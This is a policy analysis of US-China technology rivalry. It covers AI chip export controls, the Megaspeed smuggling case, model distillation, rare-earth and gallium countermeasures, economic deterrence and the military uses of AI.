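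The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites a report that Nvidia soon responded to the rule by telling its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may move to other countries.

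Chipmakers also face new limits. A Chinese company could try to get round the controls by designing an AI chip and ordering it from a foreign factory as if it were something else. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has official approval or other evidence, such as a low transistor count, rules this out. The November rule gives designers from countries that need a licence to buy AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

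US export controls on chips still have a large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The controls do not apply because no chip leaves the country. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to cloud access, but it had not become law by early December.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

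Besides renting computing power legally, China gets restricted chips through smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

Much of their evidence is private, but they also use public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged between $350,000 and $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

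The trade statistics are evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't prove the total. The trade category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, and the 2026 figures may include some licensed chips. SemiAnalysis also sells its supply-chain estimates, so outsiders cannot fully check them. Even so, there is no obvious innocent explanation for so many expensive servers reaching China through countries that add little value to them.

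Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out compute and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, has become the main test of enforcement. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and in June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

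The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to Alice Huang. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

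The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion but not saying that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

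Whatever the investigation finds, the case shows why legal rentals made smuggling harder to detect. Until November, a company could legally buy thousands of chips for a Malaysian data centre and rent them all to Chinese customers. An order that large was not a sign of smuggling, so inspectors had to check whether the chips were still in the data centre.

### Distillation of American models

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This gives the developer some of the benefit of another company's compute without needing the same chips. The developer still needs compute to train its own model and serve users, and it has to wait until the stronger model exists.

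On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

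Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls can do little to keep China's models behind unless American companies also stop distillation, because a developer can query an American model without any restricted chips.

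### Limits on investment

The United States also restricts investment in Chinese AI. President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. American investors may not fund a Chinese company that develops an AI model for purely military or mass-surveillance uses, or one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must notify the Treasury if the model took more than 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so by itself it would have triggered only a notification. The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares. In December 2025 Congress put the restrictions into law and extended them to more countries and technologies.

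One aim of the US investment controls was to withhold the advice and contacts that come with American venture capital. American investors were once important to Chinese AI. Weinstein and Luong (2023) found in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* that American investors took part in 17 per cent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Those deals accounted for 37 per cent of the money raised, although that figure includes other investors' contributions.

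American venture investment in China had already dropped before the US investment restrictions arrived, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters reported in August 2023. The drop coincided with China's crackdown on its technology companies and a worldwide decline in venture capital. Investors may also have anticipated the restrictions, so the effect of the restrictions themselves is hard to isolate.

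US investment controls probably have a small effect compared with the chip controls. A Chinese company that loses an American investor can look for a Chinese one, but no Chinese supplier can yet replace Nvidia's best chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's leading developers have repeatedly named limited access to compute as a core constraint on competing at the frontier.

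### How policy could change the compute gap

Rhodium Group compares two policies that the United States might follow until 2030. For each, it divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Both scenarios assume Washington closes the unregulated routes. Rhodium Group calculates each scenario twice, with weak and strong growth in China's own chip production.

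| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group says that strict enforcement would double the US lead over China in compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. The effect by 2030 depends heavily on how quickly Chinese chip factories increase their output. If output grows slowly, China would have about 6 per cent as much compute as the United States under strict controls, instead of 20 per cent under the transactional policy. If it grows quickly, China would have 20 per cent under strict controls, instead of 33 per cent.

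The table also helps to test the objection that strict controls would push China into making its own chips. If this is entirely true, strict controls lead to strong growth and the transactional policy to weak growth. The gap in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, but strict controls still give the United States a larger lead in 2027. On this measure, the objection would count against strict controls only after 2030, unless they led to even faster growth than Rhodium Group assumes.

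Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. China would then continue to pursue self-reliance without the United States getting the full benefit of either approach.

### How far behind are China's chips and models?

Estimates of Chinese chip production are closer to the weak case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output grows faster and Huawei's chips improve slowly. Epoch AI estimates around 1 per cent if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory. David Feith testified in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

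These estimates make Rhodium Group's strong case look hard to achieve. For the American lead in compute to shrink from 12 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030 under strict controls, China would have to add more than a fifth as much compute as the US over those years. China has other chip designers besides Huawei, but the country's output would still have to grow several times faster than America's.

Tao cites evidence of progress, including that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, increased its monthly capacity from 1.02 to 1.12 million wafers in a year. But those figures cover all of SMIC's chips, most of which are much simpler than AI processors. Tao also quotes a Chinese industry expert who says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

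The gap in models is much smaller. Goujon and colleagues rate China at parity with the United States and its partners as a group, on a measure that combines models' performance with how widely people use them. In a later newsletter, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead at three to six months, growing to nine as Washington and American developers act against smuggling, rental and distillation. Those measures were only weeks old at the time, so the nine-month figure is best read as a forecast.

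A rough calculation shows how a large compute gap can produce a short delay. Suppose that the effective compute behind the best models, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year in both countries. Suppose also that both devote the same share of their compute to their best models. A country with one-seventh of the compute would then be behind by

log₁₀ 7 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

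A 12-fold gap implies a delay of 13 months, and a 17-fold gap implies 15. On these assumptions, strict enforcement would add only about three months to China's delay in 2027. Before the new measures, the US lead was three to six months, which is shorter than the calculation predicts. This fits the view that distillation and published research have helped Chinese developers catch up.

Besides delaying better models, a compute shortage limits how many copies of a model a country can run. Even with an equally good model, a country with one-seventh of its rival's compute can put only about one-seventh as many AI agents to work on research or other tasks. The shortage may therefore affect what the country can do with a model more than the model's quality.

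### Denial or dependence

The case for denying China advanced computing is strongest if recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build better AI, is near. In its most advanced form, models would build their successors unaided, which Rhodium Group considers not yet possible but perhaps approaching. If progress stays steady, delaying China by another three months makes little lasting difference. But if AI makes research ten times faster, the leading country could achieve two and a half years of ordinary progress in those three months. It would also have more compute for automated research, so its lead could keep growing.

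The AI developer Anthropic and others who favour tight controls also make a safety argument. If fully automated AI research is dangerous enough that the United States should slow its own work, they argue, it can do so without falling behind only if China slows down too. Controls would then give the United States time for caution as well as a lead. This assumes that American companies would use the time for caution, and a government that feared losing its lead might press them to go faster.

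Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls regard recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. They argue that controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes how selling China better American chips could leave Huawei with fewer customers in China and slow its expansion abroad. In this account, American companies would earn money for research, Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and Washington would keep the option of cutting off sales in a later dispute.

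Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. As the previous section showed, Chinese firms facing export controls were much more likely to report raising their research spending. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports that a September 2026 study went further and concluded that the controls had helped China fix weak points in its supply chain. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes more moderately that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment in innovation at home.

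Selling China more chips probably wouldn't hold Huawei back for now. Huawei's output depends mainly on how much memory and how many advanced wafers it can get, and Chinese demand for compute exceeds the supply, so Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's sales. Beijing was also pursuing self-reliance well before the October 2022 export controls, and it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip when Washington allowed them. A government that fears being cut off has reason to build up its own suppliers even if it can buy American chips today. The argument for selling chips to keep China dependent is stronger over the long run, because Chinese investors may put less money into new factories if they expect Nvidia to take most of the market.

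The leverage is also limited because a chip keeps working for years after its sale. If Washington stopped sales during a crisis, China would lose future deliveries but keep everything it had bought. Renting gives much more leverage because an American cloud company can cut off access at once. The transactional scenario is therefore a better way to keep China dependent than selling H200s. But a customer can download a model it has trained on rented chips and keep it after losing access.

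CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are aimed at AI and the compute it requires more than at semiconductors themselves. By that standard, denial can be working even while China's chip industry grows, as long as China has less compute than it would have had without the controls. The dependence camp can reply that a lead in compute matters little if Chinese models stay only a few months behind.

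The most important evidence that would help to settle the dispute is whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether that faster research needs a great deal of compute. The case for denying China compute becomes much stronger if developers with many more chips begin to move well ahead of the rest, but a lead in compute gives less protection if progress depends mainly on ideas that spread quickly.

China's purchases would test dependence more directly. If Washington allows H200 sales again and Chinese companies cancel orders for Huawei's chips, American sales are displacing a rival. If they instead buy every chip that Nvidia and Huawei can supply, the American sales are adding to China's compute. If Washington won a concession by threatening to close Chinese cloud accounts, that would also be evidence of dependence.

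Comparing the growth of China's chip output with its earlier rate will show whether denying China chips speeds up self-reliance. Production of high-bandwidth memory deserves particular attention, but a jump soon after the H200 halt would be weak evidence by itself, since new factories take years to build and the investment would have begun before the halt.

The gap between American and Chinese models after February 2027 will be harder to interpret, because Washington and American developers acted against smuggling, chip rental and distillation at almost the same time. A wider gap would not show which measure had worked, but comparing Chinese developers could help. If those that had relied on rented chips fall behind while those that trained in China do not, the limits on remote access are the likely cause. If those that had distilled American models most heavily fall behind wherever they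 trained, lost access to those models is a better explanation.

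## What can China withhold in return, and do the two threats restrain each other?

China's main reply to American chip controls is to withhold refined minerals, especially rare earths and gallium. This threat helped persuade Washington to suspend an important export control in 2025, but it did not prevent the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

### Who needs China's minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China mined roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply in 2024, by US Geological Survey figures, and refines more than 90 per cent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). As with cobalt, a country with its own ore may therefore still depend on China to refine it.

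Two rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles use such magnets, and chipmaking machines use strong magnets to position silicon wafers precisely. Chip factories also need sputtering targets, blocks of very pure material from which a machine deposits thin films on a wafer. Some of these targets contain rare earths.

AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so a gallium shortage would affect AI less directly, through the gallium nitride chips that data centres use to manage their power supply. Weapons are more exposed, because modern radars rely on gallium, infrared sensors on germanium, and ammunition primers on antimony. China refines nearly 60 per cent of the world's germanium and mines almost half of its antimony, according to the Mining.com article *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to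 US*.

Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* cites an estimate that one battery of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, needs about 77 kilograms of gallium. At the record price of April 2026, $1,850 a kilogram, that would cost about $142,000, while the whole battery costs around a billion dollars or more. The Pentagon could easily afford the gallium at that price, but it could not build the battery's radar without it.

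New supply is slow to arrive. The Pentagon and other US agencies are funding gallium plants, which Hart and Funaiole expect to reach full output in mid-2027 at the earliest. Recycling helps only a little, because the scrap comes from gallium that China produced. Washington has launched Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. That budget could easily cover a large gallium reserve, since the world uses less than 1,000 tonnes a year, worth under $1.9 billion even at the record price. But building the reserve during a shortage would make the shortage worse.

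Chinese rare-earth magnets will probably take longer to replace. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, to protect it from cheap Chinese competition. The large magnet factory planned under that deal was not due to start until 2028.

### From licences to control over foreign goods

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. The Swedish National China Centre's *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) concludes that this first round of controls, which also covered graphite and antimony, was mainly a response to American chip restrictions. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened those restrictions, Beijing all but banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military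 users.

In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, to any country.

The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. Beijing added five more rare earths, some battery materials, synthetic diamonds, and the equipment and know-how for refining rare earths. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad: some magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export such an item if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, or one dollar's worth in a $1,000 part.

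Beijing intended to refuse licences for military uses. It would have decided case by case on items for making advanced logic and memory chips, and for AI research with potential military uses. The law firm Pillsbury compares the notice to the foreign direct product rule, which Washington had threatened to use against ASML.

### What the truce suspended

President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October rules, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50% stake. The United States had announced that rule ten days before China announced its own. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months.

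| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Chinese rules of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

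Official announcements give two end dates for the truce, though news reports often give only 10 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) confirms 10 January for the American rule, and China's Commerce Ministry chose the same day for its October rules. The ministry set 27 January for the other suspension, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

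The US and Chinese governments disagree about what China promised. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, in effect removing the controls it had imposed since 2023. China's Commerce Ministry announced only that it would suspend the October measures and work out the details. It later also suspended the near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but kept the licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025.

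The gallium trade shows that a suspension can achieve little. China's total exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered when Hart and Funaiole wrote in May 2026. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, told investors that Beijing had approved permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for those in the United States. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, worry about military uses, a wish to favour Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep leverage. Outsiders cannot tell which of these apply, so a government can use a licensing system to apply pressure without admitting it.

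*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 without resolving their disputes over chips and export controls. They were expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### How economic threats differ from nuclear ones

Each government can now seriously damage the other's industry, which invites comparison with nuclear deterrence. A simple condition shows what a Chinese threat has to achieve. Suppose a new chip control is worth B to Washington, and losing Chinese minerals would cost it L. Let p₁ be the chance that China withholds the minerals if Washington goes ahead, and p₀ the chance that it withholds them anyway. The threat deters Washington only if

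(p₁ − p₀) × L > B

If L is 100, p₁ is 80 per cent and p₀ is 10 per cent, the threat outweighs any control worth less than 70. But if China would withhold the minerals half the time even when Washington holds back, the threat outweighs only controls worth less than 30. A threat therefore works only with a believable promise not to carry it out if the other side holds back. The gallium shortage during the truce weakens China's promise. Washington's promise is also weak, because many American officials want to deny China advanced chips however it behaves.

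Nuclear weapons can destroy a country within hours, so L is enormous. Economic threats do less harm and work more slowly, though China's threat works faster than Washington's. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) recounts how China's April 2025 licence requirements soon threatened to stop factories in the United States and Europe. In October 2025, shipments of some rare-earth products stalled even before new rules took effect, because exporters were unsure which licences they needed, according to the consultancy Project Blue. Factories use up minerals, while chips already bought keep working, so in a short crisis Washington could match the speed of a Chinese mineral embargo only by cutting off access to rented chips.

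A government can also reverse an embargo, unlike a nuclear strike. Economic threats are therefore safer to carry out, so they are easier to believe and governments carry them out more often. The concessions they win are easy to reverse too, and by late 2026 Washington and Beijing were renewing theirs only two months at a time.

Nuclear deterrence is most fragile when one side could destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. An American chip embargo would leave China's refineries intact, so neither side can disarm the other by acting first. But each can prepare for retaliation. Washington could fill its mineral stockpiles before tightening controls, and Beijing could import as many chips as possible before cutting off minerals. China's October rules on refining equipment and know-how would have had a similar effect by making it harder for other countries to build the plants that would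 end their dependence on China.

Those plants and stockpiles gradually weaken an economic threat. An embargo causes a shortage that lasts from when stocks run out until new supply arrives. In May 2026 the new American gallium plants were at least 13 months from full output, so a six-month stock would have left a shortage of at least seven months. The shortage China can threaten shrinks as construction advances and stocks grow. A nuclear arsenal keeps its force however long the target has to prepare, unless the target finds a way to destroy it or defend against it.

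A government's willingness to act also depends on what an embargo costs its own companies. China can withhold gallium at little cost to its producers because the market is so small. Broader controls cost China more. The October rules would have affected manufacturers in countries outside the dispute, giving them a reason to look for other suppliers. American chip controls cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and Nvidia lobbies against them. But that cost matters less to officials whose aim is to deprive China of compute.

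### When has the threat worked?

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of Washington giving way. The United States announced it on 29 September 2025, China announced its new mineral controls on 9 October, and by the end of October each side had agreed to suspend its own measure. The deal included other concessions, such as Chinese purchases of soybeans and action on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. But the Chinese ministry's statement presented the two suspensions together, and they had the same length, which suggests that they were linked.

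Two other cases are less certain. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal on magnets, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign, to avoid endangering the truce. There are probably more such cases, since officials rarely announce the measures they decide against.

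The threat has also failed. China's 2023 controls on gallium and germanium did not stop Washington from restricting high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and Washington did not back down after the near-ban that followed. The difference in 2025 was probably the size of the possible loss. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent of its annual output, whereas a shortage of rare-earth magnets could stop car factories.

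The chip rule of November 2026 is harder to interpret. On 9 November both governments extended their main truce measures. A week later, three days before Trump met Xi, Washington issued the rule. American officials were already preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), so they were aware of the risk. The Treasury helped write the rule, as The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the trade talks with China.

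Beijing threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet on 24 November, a day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, Beijing extended its suspension of the near-ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing was waiting to see how Washington enforced the rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

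The Chinese threat therefore did not prevent the rule, though it may have influenced Washington's choice of targets. Both the rule and the blacklisting a week later hit companies outside China, while the Affiliates Rule, which would have hit many Chinese companies directly, stayed suspended. But a simpler explanation is that the rented and smuggled chips were passing through South-East Asia.

American politics also affected the timing, because a threat from Beijing has less influence on Washington when inaction becomes politically damaging at home. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days before the rule, and The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that members of Congress who favour a tougher line on China used the scandal to push for three bills restricting technology exports.

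China still has time to respond by restoring its mineral controls before the chip rule takes full effect. Its two suspensions end on 10 and 27 January, while data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain American licences. If China restores the controls and Washington then grants generous licences or delays enforcement, that would be strong evidence that the threat works.

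These threats do not depend on AI more advanced than today's. But more powerful AI could weaken China's deterrent, because it would make denying China compute more valuable to Washington. In the condition above, B would rise while L stayed the same. An administration that expected recursive self-improvement within a year or two might accept a severe shortage of magnets to keep the US lead in AI.

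### Deterrence by design

Some advocates want governments to use economic deterrence deliberately, announcing in advance which actions they would penalize, how, and what the other side could do to end the penalty. A mistake would reduce employment and output rather than destroy cities, and governments could raise or lower the pressure in small steps. Leaders would have reason to take such threats seriously, because economic crises often drive them from office. Trade also keeps officials in regular contact. The two governments could use the US-China Board of Trade, which held its first meeting on 13 November 2026, to explain threats before carrying them out.

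China's response to the chip rule fell well short of this model because it did not specify a penalty or the level of enforcement that would trigger one. This vagueness lets Beijing hold back if retaliating would harm China, without appearing to back down, but it also leaves Washington unsure which decisions would avoid a penalty.

The main weakness of economic deterrence is that each use encourages the target to reduce its dependence. In 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea, China reportedly stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan then helped to finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and over the following decade cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 to about 60 per cent. American chip controls have likewise pushed Chinese companies to spend more on research. A threat deters only if the target takes it seriously, and a threat taken seriously can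 have this effect even if the government never carries it out.

Each side needs long enough to replace what the other supplies that the threats will remain useful for some years. China first restricted gallium in 2023, and the American replacements will not be fully running before mid-2027. Japan was still buying most of its rare earths from China after ten years of trying to reduce its dependence. But a truce gives both sides time to become less dependent, which weakens the threats that keep the truce in place.

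China's leverage may fade before America's. If the new plants open on time, the United States could have its own gallium in 2027 and many more magnets from 2028, while China would still be well behind in compute in 2030 even in Rhodium Group's strong case for Chinese chipmaking. Beijing would then have more reason to demand concessions soon, and Washington would have more reason to keep extending the truce until the plants are ready. But mining and refining projects often run late, and a gallium plant would not supply dysprosium or terbium.

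## Does less access to AI make a rival's military weaker?

Chip controls weaken a rival's armed forces only if the resulting shortage affects military uses of AI. It can hardly affect some uses, such as target recognition by drones, which runs on a processor small enough for the drone to carry. But it could greatly hinder others, such as training the models that are best at cyber attack.

| Military use | Need for frontier models and large data centres | What else it depends on |
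|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Low | Cheap manufacture, sensors, battlefield data |
| Intelligence and targeting | Low for recognising objects, higher for sifting speech and text in bulk | Satellites, drones, trained analysts |
| Planning | A capable model, but few copies of it | Good information, staff who can check the results |
| Logistics | Low | Accurate stock records, transport |
| Arms production | Low so far | Factories, skilled workers, materials |
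| Cyber operations | High for training the best models, low for a single attack | Skilled operators, weaknesses in the target |

These ratings are rough, since armed forces publish little about the compute they use.

### Cheap drones and *The LLM Mirage*

The war in Ukraine is the clearest evidence that a little AI can change the cost of fighting. In a March 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that small attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time under manual control, partly because jamming cuts the pilot's radio link, and 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they can steer themselves.

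Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100. The average cost of a hit is the cost of one drone divided by its success rate:

Manual control: $500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300

Self-guided: $600 / 0.75 = $800

Bondar's success rates are field estimates rather than results of controlled tests. But at these prices, the guidance would pay for itself even if it raised the success rate only from 15 to 18 per cent.

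Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, use Ukraine's drones to challenge the basis of American chip policy. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into building it. They report that Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, and runs them on Nvidia modules about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also cite a Chinese dataset, Zhousidun, made for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Controls based on the size of a model or data centre would miss both Ukraine's models and the Chinese dataset.

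Gupta and Reddie also consider the thresholds politically fragile. Washington never defined what it meant by turning AI into a weapon, so it could approve H200 sales to China without having to show that the danger had fallen. They would define an AI weapon by what the system can do and what its user intends, and would measure both with regularly updated tests.

Their argument is convincing for guided drones, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant for other weapons. Their evidence includes strong language models that Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with the controls. But DeepSeek trained on H800s, which were legal only because the first American rule left a gap that BIS closed in 2023. This is better evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than that compute doesn't matter. Capability tests would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips in a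 shipment but can't examine a foreign army's targeting software.

Cheap AI is only part of what a drone attack needs. Ukraine's attack on several Russian air bases in June 2025 relied at least as much on months of secret preparation as on software. Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries and drove them deep into Russia. Its security service said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes. American officials estimated that the attack hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, roughly half of what Ukraine claimed.

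### Intelligence, planning and production

Recognising vehicles in satellite images doesn't need a frontier model either. The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs, combines data from many sensors to help staff choose targets. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match the more than 2,000 people in a targeting cell during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war. Still, most of that gain came before Palantir began offering Anthropic's Claude models to defence customers in November 2024.

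Sifting intercepted speech and text takes far more compute. The Associated Press found that in March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI services nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An army that rents its data centres can lose access to them, though it may be able to move to another provider.

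The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. No public evidence shows how much Claude contributed compared with the aircraft, missiles and human analysts. Figures on how heavily an army uses AI don't show how many of the resulting targets were correct.

Published claims about AI in military planning are mostly about speed. According to an October 2025 Reuters report, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system built on DeepSeek's model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They thought the same task would take human planners 48 hours. A faster assessment is useful only if the scenarios resemble the actual war.

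Logistics software has never needed much compute. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military planned the movement of tens of thousands of vehicles, people and pieces of cargo with DART, an AI scheduling tool that ran on the computers of the day. AI can also help plan arms production. In December 2025, the US Navy announced a $448 million programme to use Palantir software in shipbuilding, and said that a trial had cut the time needed to plan submarine schedules from 160 hours to under 10 minutes. But faster planning will not produce many more submarines if a shipyard is short of welders and parts.

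China's advantage in arms production comes from its factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that factories using open-weight models produce industrial data that improves later AI systems, and that this process doesn't require the most advanced chips. If so, controls on training compute would do little to slow this kind of progress.

### What Chinese procurement records show

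The Pentagon's annual report on China, as DefenseScoop (2025) summarises it, found that in 2024 Beijing was investing in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the joint report cites tender and contract records in which the Chinese military sought servers to run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. Other records concern attack exercises on practice networks, medical notes, and software development on isolated military networks.

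Chinese military buyers also want American chips. A university with close ties to the armed forces bought Nvidia H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Radio Free Asia (2026) found that a blacklisted supercomputing centre in Jinan had bought Nvidia graphics cards and small desktop AI computers, though the records don't show any military use. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the US-China commission concluded in its 2026 annual report that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail American ones. Military buyers would have less reason to risk buying restricted chips if Chinese ones worked as well for them.

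These records show what units wanted or bought but provide little evidence of whether it worked. The Pentagon thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for its planned AI-enabled warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

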